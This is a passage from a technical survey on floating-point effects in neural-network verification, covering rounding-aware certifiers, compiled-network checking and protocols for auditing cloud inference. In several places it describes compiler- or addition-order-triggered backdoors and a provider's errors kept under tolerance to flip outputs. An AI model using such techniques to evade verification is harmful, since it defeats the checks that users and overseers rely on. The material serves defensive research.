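Chen and colleagues didn't run a formal verifier on the networks, so their results don't include a false certificate. A certificate for small changes to every pixel would often not cover the trigger, which can change a few pixels by a lot. But the results do show that a safety check on the uncompiled network can miss behaviour that the compiled one has.

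Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor without removing it. On three of the networks, the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, compared with 10%, 10% and 1% for clean networks.

Chen and colleagues also looked for "natural triggers" in 100 of the most downloaded Hugging Face models, which nobody had tampered with for this purpose. They adjusted images until a model's two highest scores were almost equal, checked whether compilation changed the predicted class, and then replaced as many pixels as possible with random values. The remaining pixels counted as a trigger if compilation still changed the prediction at least 80% of the time. They found triggers for 31 models.

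This is weaker evidence of danger than the planted backdoors. The triggers are large. In one example the search removed 25,373 pixels, which would leave about half of an image of the usual 224-by-224 size. The method also starts from a near-tie and doesn't let an attacker freely choose the class. The results still confirm that widely used models have inputs for which compilation changes the answer, as Jia and Rinard's continuity argument would suggest.

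### Checking the compiled network

Most earlier studies of deep-learning compilers looked for ordinary bugs. According to Chen and colleagues, NNSmith found faults such as incorrect simplification of expressions, and GenCog found invalid memory accesses in TVM. Another tool, MT-DLComp, detects numerical drift caused by compilation. But such tools typically report only large deviations, so they would miss the tiny ones that these backdoors rely on.

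Translation validation checks each compilation separately. A validator turns the network before and after compilation into logical formulas, and a solver searches for an input on which their outputs differ. If the solver proves that no such input exists, this compilation was correct, even if the compiler has bugs that affect other networks. Users must trust the validator and its solver instead of the compiler. Chen and colleagues cite a validator for MLIR, a framework for building compilers, but the validator supports only a limited set of rewrites and mainly looks for logical errors.

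Deciding what should count as a difference is harder. A validator that compares exact float32 results would reject the folded normalisation layer because of inputs like x = 2. One that compares the real-arithmetic functions would accept reassociation but miss a backdoor that depends on rounding. A more useful validator would prove that, for every input in the verified region, each of the compiled program's scores is within some amount E of the real-arithmetic model's. A certificate with a margin above 2E would then remain valid. Chen and colleagues leave verifying such numerical deviations to future work.

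A verified compiler comes with a proof that it preserves the meaning of every program it compiles, so users don't need to check each compilation. CompCert, a compiler for C, is the best-known example. Such a compiler can't reorder floating-point sums unless its definition of "meaning" allows the results to change. A verified compiler for neural networks would first need a precise definition of a network's meaning, which ONNX doesn't provide. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a working group that is preparing a version of ONNX for safety-related systems. This version might fill some of the gaps, but they describe the group's work as still embryonic. The proof would also have to cover the hardware maker's kernels, or the compiler would have to avoid them.

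Another approach is to verify the compiled program itself instead of proving the compiler correct. Cordeiro and colleagues say that existing software verifiers could do this in principle if they had the source code of every library involved, but that the size and complexity of neural network code make it difficult. A partial version is to export and verify the graph after the compiler has folded and merged its layers. This covers the new weights, but not the order of additions or the choice of instructions.

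### Aviation requirements

Aviation guidance makes the developer responsible for showing that the implemented model preserves the meaning of the trained one. Here too, the result depends on what "preserves" means. Requiring identical bits would rule out most of the optimisations above, while allowing a tolerance requires the developer to bound the error and explain why an error of that size is harmless.

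The main standard is still a draft, called ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by its European counterpart, EUROCAE. A committee presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target publication date of June 2026 and mentioned about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026, with supporting documents to follow in June 2027. The draft treats the models, the data processing they need and their hardware or software implementation as a single unit for assurance, so a proof about the trained model alone would cover only part of it.

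The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and closed the comment period in March 2026, but has not yet responded to the comments, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. In June 2026, EASA released a new version of its concept paper, which now covers reinforcement learning and more advanced automation.

The first issue of ARP6983 will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change after training. It will also exclude the most critical functions, because it will go no higher than level C on a scale where level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

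## Verification methods that model the deployed arithmetic

To show that an implementation keeps a proved property, a developer needs a verifier that accounts for the implementation's arithmetic. Some methods analyze the real-arithmetic model and add an allowance for rounding, while others reason about the exact bits the program computes. Bit-exact reasoning loses no precision in principle, but it has worked only for very small networks. Allowances suit much larger networks, although a method that puts them in the wrong place can lose nearly all of its certificates.

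### ERAN's charge on every product

ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zürich, includes three tools of the first kind, DeepZ, DeepPoly and GPUPoly. They use abstract interpretation, which runs the network on a whole region of inputs at once to compute bounds that hold for every input in it. DeepZ and DeepPoly differ in the shape of these bounds, and GPUPoly is a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors.

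DeepPoly stores an interval for each neuron, along with lower and upper bounds that are linear expressions in the previous layer's neurons. To bound a neuron tightly, it substitutes these expressions layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. For example, suppose a = 2x and b = x, where x lies between 0 and 1. Using intervals alone, a − b lies between −1 and 2, but substitution reduces it to x, which lies between 0 and 1.

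GPUPoly does the substitution with matrix products in interval arithmetic, rounding outwards to cover its own rounding errors. It also widens each product by one unit in the last place in both directions to cover the network's rounding errors. It adds no separate margin for the network's additions, because its own additions already round outwards in the same number format and so cover a network that adds in the same order.

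GPUPoly's developers claim that the result holds for any order of addition. Murray accepts this, but his explanation of why the additions need no extra allowance for rounding error covers only the order that the analysis itself uses. The earlier sum of 2⁵³, 512 ones and −2⁵³ suggests that the claim is too broad. If such an analysis added the ones first, its float64 interval would run from 508 to 517, but a machine that adds from left to right outputs 0. Szász and colleagues claim that existing sound verifiers bound only the full-precision model. This is too harsh on GPUPoly, but GPUPoly's protection may depend on the network and the analysis adding in the same order.

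A more immediate problem is that GPUPoly's bounds are too wide to prove much about float32 networks. GPUPoly covers a network by analysing it in the network's own precision, float64 or float32, and in float32 the outward rounding builds up during substitution and widens the bounds. On four of the five image classifiers that Murray tested, the float32 mode verified at most 0.02% of the test images.

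For a fairer comparison, Murray modified GPUPoly to keep its analysis in float64 but widen each product by the float32 rounding error. The modified version is not sound for a float32 network, because it doesn't fully account for float32 additions or for rounding the input to float32. Murray deliberately favored GPUPoly this way, since the modified version verifies at least as many images as one that also accounted for the additions.

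### Why a larger Lipschitz constant is not enough

Murray's own certifier starts from the Lipschitz method described earlier, in which a constant L limits how fast the margin can change. The floating-point execution has no useful such constant, because rounding makes its output jump.

For example, a program that adds 2²⁰ to x and then subtracts it returns x in real arithmetic, so L is 1. In float32, numbers just above 2²⁰ are 1/8 apart, so the program returns 0 for x = 1/16 and 1/8 for the next float32 number. The output changes about 17 million times as much as the input. Some constant would cover all such jumps, because float32 has finitely many inputs, but it would be far too large to certify anything.

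For the same reason, adding rounding terms to a tool that computes Lipschitz constants does not produce a valid check. Murray makes this point about DeepJ, which can include such terms and computes constants that hold only near a given input.

### Adding a rounding bound to the check

Murray keeps the real-arithmetic constant and bounds the rounding separately. Let m(x) be the margin that the deployed network computes at the input x. The certifier accepts x at radius ε if, for every competing class,

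m(x) > L·ε + E_centre + E_ball.

E_centre bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E_ball bounds it at every input within ε of x. Both are necessary because the argument goes from floating-point to real arithmetic at x, then back to floating point at the other input. The real-arithmetic margin at x is at least m(x) − E_centre. Moving to another input within ε lowers it by at most L·ε, and computing it there in floating point lowers it by at most E_ball more. If the inequality holds, the computed margin is positive at every input within ε of x.

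To find these bounds, the certifier goes through the network one layer at a time and updates two numbers that hold for every input in the region. The first, r, is an upper limit on the Euclidean length of the layer's real-arithmetic output. It starts at the length of x plus ε. The second, D, limits how far the floating-point output can be from the real-arithmetic one. It starts at zero because the network receives x exactly. For a ReLU layer with weights W, bias b and n inputs, the new values are

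r′ = ‖W‖ r + ‖b‖,

D′ = (‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖) D + κ‖|W|‖ r + u‖b‖,

plus a tiny term for results close to zero. Here ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, and |W| is W with all its weights made positive. The rounding factor κ is roughly (n + 1)u when nu is small. The formula for D′ uses |W| because the rounding error depends on the size of each product, not its sign.

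Suppose a float32 layer has 128 inputs and no bias, with ‖W‖ = 1, ‖|W|‖ = 5, r = 30 and D = 0.001. Then κ is about 7.7 × 10⁻⁶. The existing deviation passes through almost unchanged, and the layer adds about 0.0012, so D′ is about 0.0022. In the last layer, the certifier adds the errors of the two competing scores.

The certifier must also rule out overflow for the whole region. For each neuron, it applies the earlier test on the sum of the products' absolute values, with an allowance for the bias, and checks the largest single product. The inputs to these products are rounded, so the overflow check for a layer uses the previous layer's D. Once the layer passes, the certifier can compute that layer's D. D is zero at the start, so the reasoning isn't circular.

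### Tightening the bound with a float64 run

The bound D assumes the worst possible rounding in every layer, so it is usually much larger than the real error. Before deployment, a developer can run the same weights in float64 and measure the difference. Murray measures the difference between the last hidden layer's float32 and float64 outputs at x, then adds a tiny worst-case bound on the error of the float64 run. The total replaces D in the calculation of E_centre.

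A float64 run at x can tighten the r used in E_ball, although a measurement at one point cannot bound the error at the other inputs in the region. Multiplying spectral norms layer after layer usually makes r much larger than the true length of the layer's output. The certifier instead takes the length measured at x and adds ε times the product of the spectral norms up to that layer, plus a small allowance for float64 rounding. The ε term bounds how far the output can move within the region.

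The method needs tight upper bounds on the spectral norms. One simple upper bound is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. On Murray's models, simple formulas like this overestimated each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16, which would make the product over all the layers 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ times too large.

Gram iteration bounds the spectral norm more tightly than the Frobenius norm does. It repeatedly replaces a matrix A with AᵀA, which squares the spectral norm each time, then takes the Frobenius norm of the result and undoes the squaring with square roots. For example, a 128 × 128 matrix that preserves the length of every vector has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 11.3, but after 12 iterations the bound is 1.0006. The earlier certifier by Tobler, Syeda and Murray did this in exact fractions, which took tens of hours for the first layer of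 the CIFAR-10 network. The new certifier multiplies the matrices in float64 and adds a bound on the rounding error at each step. It takes 19.5 seconds for the entire network, and its results differ from the exact ones by less than one part in ten billion.

### What the rounding charge costs

The table gives verified robust accuracy, the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and the tool certifies. Murray's float32 column uses both kinds of measurement, and the modified GPUPoly is the more favorable version.

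| Dataset | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, float32 | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | Modified GPUPoly, float32 | GPUPoly as shipped, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

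At float64, neither tool loses any accuracy compared with real arithmetic. At float32, Murray's method keeps at least 98% of its real-arithmetic accuracy on four datasets and 77% on CIFAR-10. The modified GPUPoly keeps nearly all of its accuracy on MNIST but only 7% on CIFAR-10, where its real-arithmetic accuracy was higher than that of Murray's method. Murray attributes the difference to where each method accounts for rounding error. His certifier subtracts one total from the final margin, while GPUPoly widens the interval for every product in the analysis, and these intervals grow as it substitutes through the layers.

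The comparison isn't entirely even. GPUPoly certifies a box of inputs, and Murray chose boxes that fit inside his own spherical regions, so GPUPoly had less to prove. But Murray's networks were trained with a method designed for Lipschitz certification, which presumably favours his certifier. The results show how much each tool loses to rounding on these networks, but they don't show which would be better on a network trained for GPUPoly.

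Without the float64 measurements, Murray's accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to 16.96%. The rounding bound grows with the norm of the input vector, while L·ε grows with the radius ε. The norm plus ε is about 207 times ε on CIFAR-10, but only 35 times ε on 62-class EMNIST, where accuracy falls little. The two networks have the same hidden layers, so network size does not explain the difference.

This also affects verifying at a slightly larger radius. On CIFAR-10, the unmeasured rounding bounds are on average 1.09 times L·ε, so using them to prove that the extra radius is sufficient would typically require more than doubling the radius. A one per cent increase may still be enough in practice, but these bounds cannot prove it.

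The certifier proved that about 99.9% of the real-arithmetic certificates on MNIST and 71% of those on CIFAR-10 also hold in float32 for every input within the standard radius, which Murray's search for counterexamples could not establish. It rejected all the certificates that Murray had refuted, and certified nothing at the standard radii on the models with very large biases.

The certifier is also fast, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per check on a laptop processor, compared with 92 to 547 milliseconds for the modified GPUPoly on a data-centre GPU. These times exclude the spectral norms, which the certifier computes once per network. The largest test used a particle-physics dataset with 500,000 test cases and a network with five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each, or about 4.2 million weights. In this test, verified robust accuracy fell from 62.69% to 61.97%.

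Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, prove that for any robust classifier of floating-point inputs, there is a floating-point network that makes identical predictions and whose robustness plain interval analysis can prove. Losses like GPUPoly's are therefore not inevitable for every network. The theorem covers formats as coarse as bfloat16, but it assumes that the network adds from left to right and doesn't show that ordinary training would find the equivalent network.

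### The assumptions behind Murray's certificates

The dot-product bound in Murray's theory holds however a kernel orders or groups its additions. But the machine-checked version, written in the proof assistant Rocq, covers only sequential addition. This gap is small because the missing step is a standard textbook result.

The program that issues the certificates is about 2,000 lines of Python, and no proof connects it to the Rocq theory. Murray checked that its real-arithmetic part exactly reproduces the output of the older verified certifier, and audited the rest. He also reports using generative AI to develop both the proofs and the program. Rocq checks a proof regardless of who wrote it, but the Python code has no comparable check. People still have to confirm that the theorem Rocq checks is the one they intended.

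The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks. Murray expects that the theory already covers convolutions with zero padding, given bounds on their spectral norms. He expects residual connections and separate normalisation layers to each need an additional error term.

Neither the certifier nor the modified GPUPoly certifies anything in float16. The certifier can't handle any layer where nu, the number of inputs times the unit roundoff, is at least 1, which rules out the CIFAR-10 network with its 3,072 inputs. The same rule would exclude any bfloat16 layer with 256 or more inputs. The theory doesn't yet cover hardware that adds 16-bit products in float32, fused operations or hardware-specific kernels. A GPU library that silently switches a float32 product to TF32 would also break its assumptions.

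### Rounding inside a mixed-integer program

FMIPVerify, which Yang, Chen and colleagues published in 2024, extends the approach of MIPVerify. According to Murray, it uses mixed-integer linear programming over an abstraction that represents floating-point values by intervals of real numbers. In such an encoding, the output y of a neuron before its ReLU no longer has to equal w·x + b. It can take any value that satisfies

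w·x + b − e ≤ y ≤ w·x + b + e,

where e is large enough to cover the neuron's rounding error. The solver then looks for an input and a set of permitted errors that together change the class. If it finds none, no rounding within those limits can do so. If it does find some, the result may be a false alarm, because the real machine might never produce that combination of errors.

This can be more precise than a Lipschitz check because the solver considers each ReLU separately instead of using one constant for the whole network. That also makes it slow, and the allowances add more possibilities for the solver to rule out. The published tests used MNIST and Fashion MNIST images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, so the networks had 49 inputs instead of 784. Murray says these networks are about a tenth of the size of his own. The solver also makes rounding errors, which require a safeguard such as Neumaier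 and Shcherbina's safe bounds.

### Verifying the C code bit by bit

A C program specifies details that an ONNX file leaves open, including the number format and the order of additions. Software verifiers can check the program directly, with the same techniques used to find bugs in device drivers.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what modelling the deployed arithmetic can reveal. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in real arithmetic. In float32, however, a C program that computes it returns 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286. A proof that relied on the function never decreasing would therefore be wrong for the C program.

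Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0 to measure how well such tools handle neural networks. It contains 912 C programs, each with a property to check, ranging from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The property holds in 450 programs and fails in 462. For individual functions, they determined whether the property holds by trying every float32 input. They constructed many of the networks so that the answer was known in advance.

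Manino and colleagues took the other networks from VNN-COMP and converted them to C, which can change the answers. They removed two of the 208 properties with known violations because none of the recorded counterexamples for those two worked in the C version. They kept the competition's "safe" labels, which are based on results from verifiers that use real arithmetic, so 125 of the benchmark's 450 safe cases do not have a guaranteed answer.

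Eight software verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time for each case.

| Tool | Correct "safe" (of 450) | Correct "unsafe" (of 462) | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

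On average, the tools answered 11% of the cases correctly and 3% wrongly, and reached no verdict on the rest. The first column matters most for certificates, and even the best tool, ESBMC, confirmed only 76 of the 450 safe cases. (The paper's authors all help develop ESBMC, but they did not change it for the study.) Most of the wrong answers are false alarms, but PeSCo's ten are false proofs, all on networks that encode logical formulas.

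The tools' success rate fell quickly with size. On average, they solved 42% of the cases with a single layer of at most ten values, but under 10% in every category of complete networks. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 reinforcement-learning cases, and no other tool solved any. No tool solved any of the 35 cases about probability densities. Among the networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit, ESBMC solved 16 of 108 cases, and ten of those 16 had layers only four neurons wide.

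Besides size, activation functions such as tanh also make verification difficult. They call C's mathematical library, and many tools have no model of how those functions behave. A tool that allows such a function to return any number will report violations that cannot happen, which probably explains many of the false alarms.

Manino and colleagues therefore gave the tools source code for the functions, taken from two libraries, MUSL and CORE-MATH, and repeated the 180 cases that use them. With MUSL, CBMC and Pinaka lost almost all their wrong answers and kept nearly all their correct ones. ESBMC solved somewhat fewer cases, presumably because it had more code to analyse. CPAChecker went from 0 verdicts to 27 and PeSCo from 3 to 37, but most were wrong. No tool gave many more correct answers. A proof that uses MUSL's code applies only to devices that run the same code, because C does not specify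 the results of these functions to the last bit.

Progress has been uneven. ESBMC's 2023 version gave 295 wrong answers on the benchmark. After an earlier edition of NeuroCodeBench exposed a faulty algorithm, the 2024 version gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. The 2025 version gave 231 correct answers and ten wrong ones, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and no wrong ones.

The method suits microcontrollers best because they often run small networks as plain C. But the proof covers only the source code, so the compiler must not reorder the arithmetic.

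### One definition for the proof and the program

Proof assistants can connect these separate pieces. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in the proof assistant Lean where developers write networks in a style similar to PyTorch. The framework turns each network into a graph in which every operation has a formal definition, which gives the network the precise meaning that ONNX lacks. The same graph can use real numbers for proofs, float32 for execution, or intervals for bounds.

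External verifiers can still do the computationally intensive search. TorchLean treats their output as a proposal and checks it against the graph, so a bug in the verifier cannot by itself create a false certificate. The shared definition also guards against mistakes unrelated to rounding. As George and colleagues point out, a certificate for the wrong padding rule or attention mask can be valid for a different network from the intended one.

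The framework does not extend this guarantee to the GPU. It can call CUDA kernels, but treats them as unverified external programs with a stated interface. For fused operations such as FlashAttention, which computes attention in small blocks, it proves that the specification equals the ordinary attention formula. The proof doesn't cover rounding, so a float32 certificate would still need a rounding bound for the kernel that actually runs.

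### How far these methods reach

Murray cites LipNeXt, a 2026 system that scales Lipschitz certification in real arithmetic to models with a billion parameters, more than 200 times as many as his largest network has. None of the methods above has been shown to produce useful float32 certificates for models close to that size.

Large models tend to use 16-bit formats and fused kernels, which Murray's theory doesn't yet handle, and this may be a larger obstacle to his approach than computing time. When he widened a network from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer, the time for a check rose from 0.5 to 4.1 milliseconds, and the time to compute the spectral norms rose from 2.8 to 192 seconds. The share of inputs lost to the rounding bound also rose, from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points, but measurement recovered about four-fifths of the loss. If every layer's spectral norm is at most 1, the rounding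 errors of successive layers roughly add up instead of multiplying, so the bound can remain useful for very deep networks.

Randomized smoothing, with the repair by Voráček and Hein, is an exception to the size limit because its proof doesn't depend on the network's weights. But the certificate requires the deployed network to compute the same function as the one that classified the noisy copies, and a server without batch invariance doesn't guarantee this.

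The table compares what each method covers, including the integer verifiers from the discussion of quantization. A dash marks a point that the descriptions cited here do not specify.

| Method | Precision | Order of addition | Fused kernels | Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUPoly | float64; float32 with heavy losses | Any order claimed, but argued only for the analysis's own | Not modelled | Weights only, with a new proof |
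| Murray's certifier | float64 and float32; nothing certified in float16 | Any order; machine-checked for sequential addition | Not modelled | Weights only, with a new proof |
| FMIPVerify | Floating point, on 7 × 7 images | Any order, if the allowance e covers it | – | – |
| Software verifiers on C code | Whatever the code specifies | Fixed by the code | Only if the C code spells them out | Possible, if the code uses integers |
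| TorchLean | float32 and real arithmetic | Fixed by the formal definition | Specified, but GPU code unverified | – |
| Bit-exact integer verifiers | Fixed-width integers | Irrelevant without overflow | Rescaling must match the hardware | Yes, one format at a time |
| Repaired randomized smoothing | Any, if the same in use | Any, if the same in use | Any, if the same in use | Any, if the same in use |

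## Checking that a run matches the verified network

A certificate that accounts for the deployed arithmetic still covers only one set of weights in certain environments, so a user relying on it has to know that an answer came from those weights in one of those environments. Users who run the network on their own device can check the weights file and pin the software versions. Customers of a cloud service see only the output, and the provider can save money by secretly lowering the precision or quantizing the weights.

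A checker can rerun the input and compare the results bit by bit, but even correct runs often differ if the GPU, kernel or batch size changes. The checker then has to make the runs agree exactly or accept small differences. Some processors can instead attest to the code they ran, but *TAO* argues that this shifts trust to the hardware maker and can slow the computation.

### Making the runs agree

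If the original run and the rerun use the same type of GPU and the same deterministic, batch-invariant kernels, one rerun is enough to check the result. For different GPUs, Srivastava and colleagues add a log of rounding decisions, so that an auditor can check that a company trained a model as agreed. The company computes each training step in float64 and rounds the result to float32. Two GPUs' float64 results differ so little that they usually round to the same float32 number. But if a value is almost halfway between two float32 numbers, one GPU may round it up and the other down. The company records which way it rounded these values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

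With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. But whether a near-halfway value is rounded up or down still depends on the trainer's GPU. A match shows that the trainer followed the procedure, although the same procedure on another GPU could have produced different weights. If a service used such a log when answering requests, a certificate would have to cover both rounding directions for near-halfway values.

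### Accepting small differences

*TAO* describes a protocol that accepts small differences and resolves disputes about larger ones.

1. **Setup.** The model's owner publishes hashes that fix the weights and the graph of operations, along with an error threshold for each operation.
2. **Run.** The provider runs the network and publishes a hash of the input and output. If nobody objects within a set period, the result stands.
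3. **Challenge.** Anyone with access to the model can rerun the input. If the results differ by more than the thresholds allow, the challenger can open a dispute.
4. **Narrowing down.** The provider splits the graph into consecutive slices, and the challenger names the first slice whose output exceeds its threshold. Both sides now agree on the input to that slice. They repeat the process within it until only one operation remains.
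5. **Ruling.** If the provider's output for that operation breaks a theoretical rounding bound, the provider loses a deposit. Otherwise, a committee reruns the operation and votes, using the tighter threshold from the setup.

Because a dispute ends at a single operation, the protocol never needs a rounding bound for the whole network. Its theoretical bounds extend the first section's bounds for single sums to other operations. Its thresholds come from running 50 inputs through each model on four types of GPU, recording how much each operation's results differed, and multiplying the largest differences by three. On the two language models tested, typical measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

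With two slices per round, a dispute took 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger did between 0.39 and 1.24 times the work of running the network once. *TAO* reports a slowdown of 0.3% on Qwen3-8B when there is no dispute. This figure compares deterministic with ordinary settings, apparently both in float32, so it leaves out the slowdown from using float32 instead of bfloat16.

Most runs go unchecked, so the protocol relies on penalties. If a cheating provider has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty must be more than 20 times what the provider saves by cheating. Such a penalty can deter a company that wants to cut costs, but it doesn't guarantee any particular unchecked answer.

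### Attacks within the tolerance

A dishonest provider could also add small errors on purpose, keeping each one below its threshold. *TAO* tests this with an attack that adjusts the outputs of many operations together to push the network towards a chosen wrong class or token. The attack always failed on all three networks, both with the measured thresholds and with thresholds three times as large. The table shows how far the failed attacks moved the margin. Its second column is calculated from the reported percentages.

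| Network | Starting margin, closest group of targets | Shift at scale 1 | Shift at scale 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | about 8 | 0.02 | 0.05–0.06 |
| ResNet-152 | about 8 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 |
| Qwen3-8B | about 18 | 0.77–0.87 | 2.05–2.26 |

Since the protocol multiplies measured errors by three, the last column is probably the relevant one.

The zero success rate is less reassuring than it sounds, because the researchers chose the attack's targets at random. For each input, they sorted the other classes into five groups by margin and picked one class from each. The closest group for ResNet-152 contains about 200 classes, so they rarely targeted the runner-up, which is the easiest to reach. Earlier, Cooper and colleagues found that the share of tokens with a margin below x is roughly 0.06x to 0.17x. If this still holds at x = 0.8, a shift of that size could change 5% to 14% of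 tokens.

The theoretical bounds give much weaker protection. When the attack only had to stay within the worst-case bounds, it succeeded in up to 58.6% of cases on BERT-large and 12.6% on Qwen3-8B. Probabilistic bounds reduced these rates to zero on BERT-large and at most 2.4% on Qwen3-8B, but they assume that errors average out to zero, which an attacker's errors need not do.

### How much margin a certificate needs

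Let s be the certified margin, and let t be the largest possible difference between an accepted run's margin and the certified network's margin on the same input. The accepted run's margin is then at least s − t, so the certificate applies to the run only if s is greater than t.

For example, suppose the certified margin is 0.5 and the checker accepts a run if every score is within 0.2 of the reference. One score can fall by 0.2 while another rises by 0.2, so t is 0.4 and the margin stays at or above 0.1. If the checker allows 0.3 per score, t is 0.6 and the margin can fall to −0.1, so a provider could return the wrong class and still pass the check. If the certificate covers only the real-arithmetic model, s must also exceed the rounding error in the checker's own run.

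By this test, a certified margin of 0.5 on ResNet-152 would withstand the shifts in the table at scale 1 but not at scale 3. Even the scale 1 result isn't proof, because a better attack might find a larger shift. A guaranteed t has to account for how the permitted errors add up across layers. Suppose a check allows each layer's output to move by a distance of 0.01, and each layer can double any error it receives. After three layers, the scores can move by 0.01 × (4 + 2 + 1) = 0.07, and the margin by up to about 0.1. Murray's layer-by-layer bound could include these permitted errors, but *TAO* rejects bounds for whole deep networks as impractical.

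No fixed tolerance preserves all of a complete verifier's certificates, since some of their margins are almost zero. To use a tolerance of t, the operator would have to require the verifier to prove a margin above t everywhere in the region, and would lose the certificates without such a margin.

Checking a run also doesn't stop environment-triggered backdoors. The earlier detector computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 or 1 in float32 depending on the order of addition. The theoretical bound is wide enough to accept both results, and the measured thresholds would be too if the GPUs used for calibration included at least one that adds in each order. A provider whose machine activates the backdoor has run the network honestly, so only a certificate that covers both orders would help.

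### Detecting lower precision in language models

Nobody has certificates for large language models, but users want to know whether a provider runs the advertised model at the advertised precision. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the provider save the 128 largest values of the model's last hidden layer once every 32 tokens. Rounding affects large values less than small ones, so machines running the same model at the same precision should nearly agree on them. A compact encoding stores each set of 128 values in 258 bytes. The checker feeds the finished text through the model in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it, and compares the resulting values with the saved ones.

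The check allows up to 38 of the 128 values to differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its magnitude. It also limits the average difference in the remaining digits. Across different GPUs and attention kernels, honest runs had at most 28 exponent mismatches, while runs with an altered prompt had at least 67. In the tests, the method detected every change of model or prompt and every bfloat16 run presented as float32. It accepted float32 runs when the checker expected bfloat16. This does not harm a customer who wants quality, but a certificate for bfloat16 need not hold in float32. Ong and colleagues also found only a small gap between bfloat16 and 8-bit floating point, and warn that reliable detection may require matching hardware.

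*INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports using this method to check text that untrusted computers generated for training a language model. The checks ran up to 100 times as fast as the generation. They can cover just a random sample of the outputs, because the computers' owners don't know which ones will be checked.

A provider can cheat by generating text with a small model and then running the large one over it to produce the saved values. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by checking the choice of tokens. Language models usually pick tokens at random, often by adding random noise to each token's score and choosing the highest total. If the provider and checker share the random seed, they add the same noise and should almost always choose the same token. Token-DiFR measures how far the checker's total for the provider's token falls below the total for its own choice, and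 averages this gap over many tokens. If the totals are 12.1 for the provider's token and 12.3 for the checker's, the gap is 0.2. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values instead.

The next table shows how well the two methods detected reduced precision on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each number is the probability that a batch from the altered model scores higher than an honest batch, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column is for a model that stores the attention results for earlier tokens in 8-bit floating point.

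| Method | Tokens | 4-bit weights | 8-bit stored attention results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 |
| Token-DiFR | 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 |
| Token-DiFR | 3,000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Activation-DiFR | 1 | 0.991 | 0.921 |
| Activation-DiFR | 4 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Activation-DiFR | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Keeping false alarms below 1% requires more data. For the 8-bit change, Token-DiFR then needed about 10,000 tokens.

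The results also depend on which differences count as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the same model at full precision with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, the average gap was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for 4-bit weights in vLLM. A tolerance wide enough for both programs would also accept 4-bit quantization, and they left the Hugging Face runs out of the honest group. On two smaller models, the choice of software made almost no difference.

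A November 2025 test covered five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. One was close to the bfloat16 reference, and another matched the 8-bit precision it advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their difference. A high score shows that something differs from the reference, but it doesn't establish that the provider lowered the precision.

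These tests are suited to detecting changes that affect many tokens. A backdoor that changes one answer in a million would barely shift the average, but one such answer is enough to make a certificate false.

### Proving the exact computation

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider convince others that it did a stated computation correctly without revealing secret data such as the weights. The checker doesn't have to rerun the network or tolerate any numerical difference. But these proofs work with whole numbers modulo a large prime. Yoon, Zhang and Liao estimate in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) that simulating floating point could make the proofs more than 1,200 times slower. Developers therefore convert the network to integers first and replace functions such as softmax with lookup tables. *NanoZK* (2026), for instance, uses 16-bit fixed-point tables.

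Modular arithmetic has its own form of overflow. For example, 3 + 5 = 1 is true modulo 7, and a dishonest provider could use such an equation to prove a false result. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime modulus of about 2³¹ and limits the size of every intermediate value so that no equation can wrap around.

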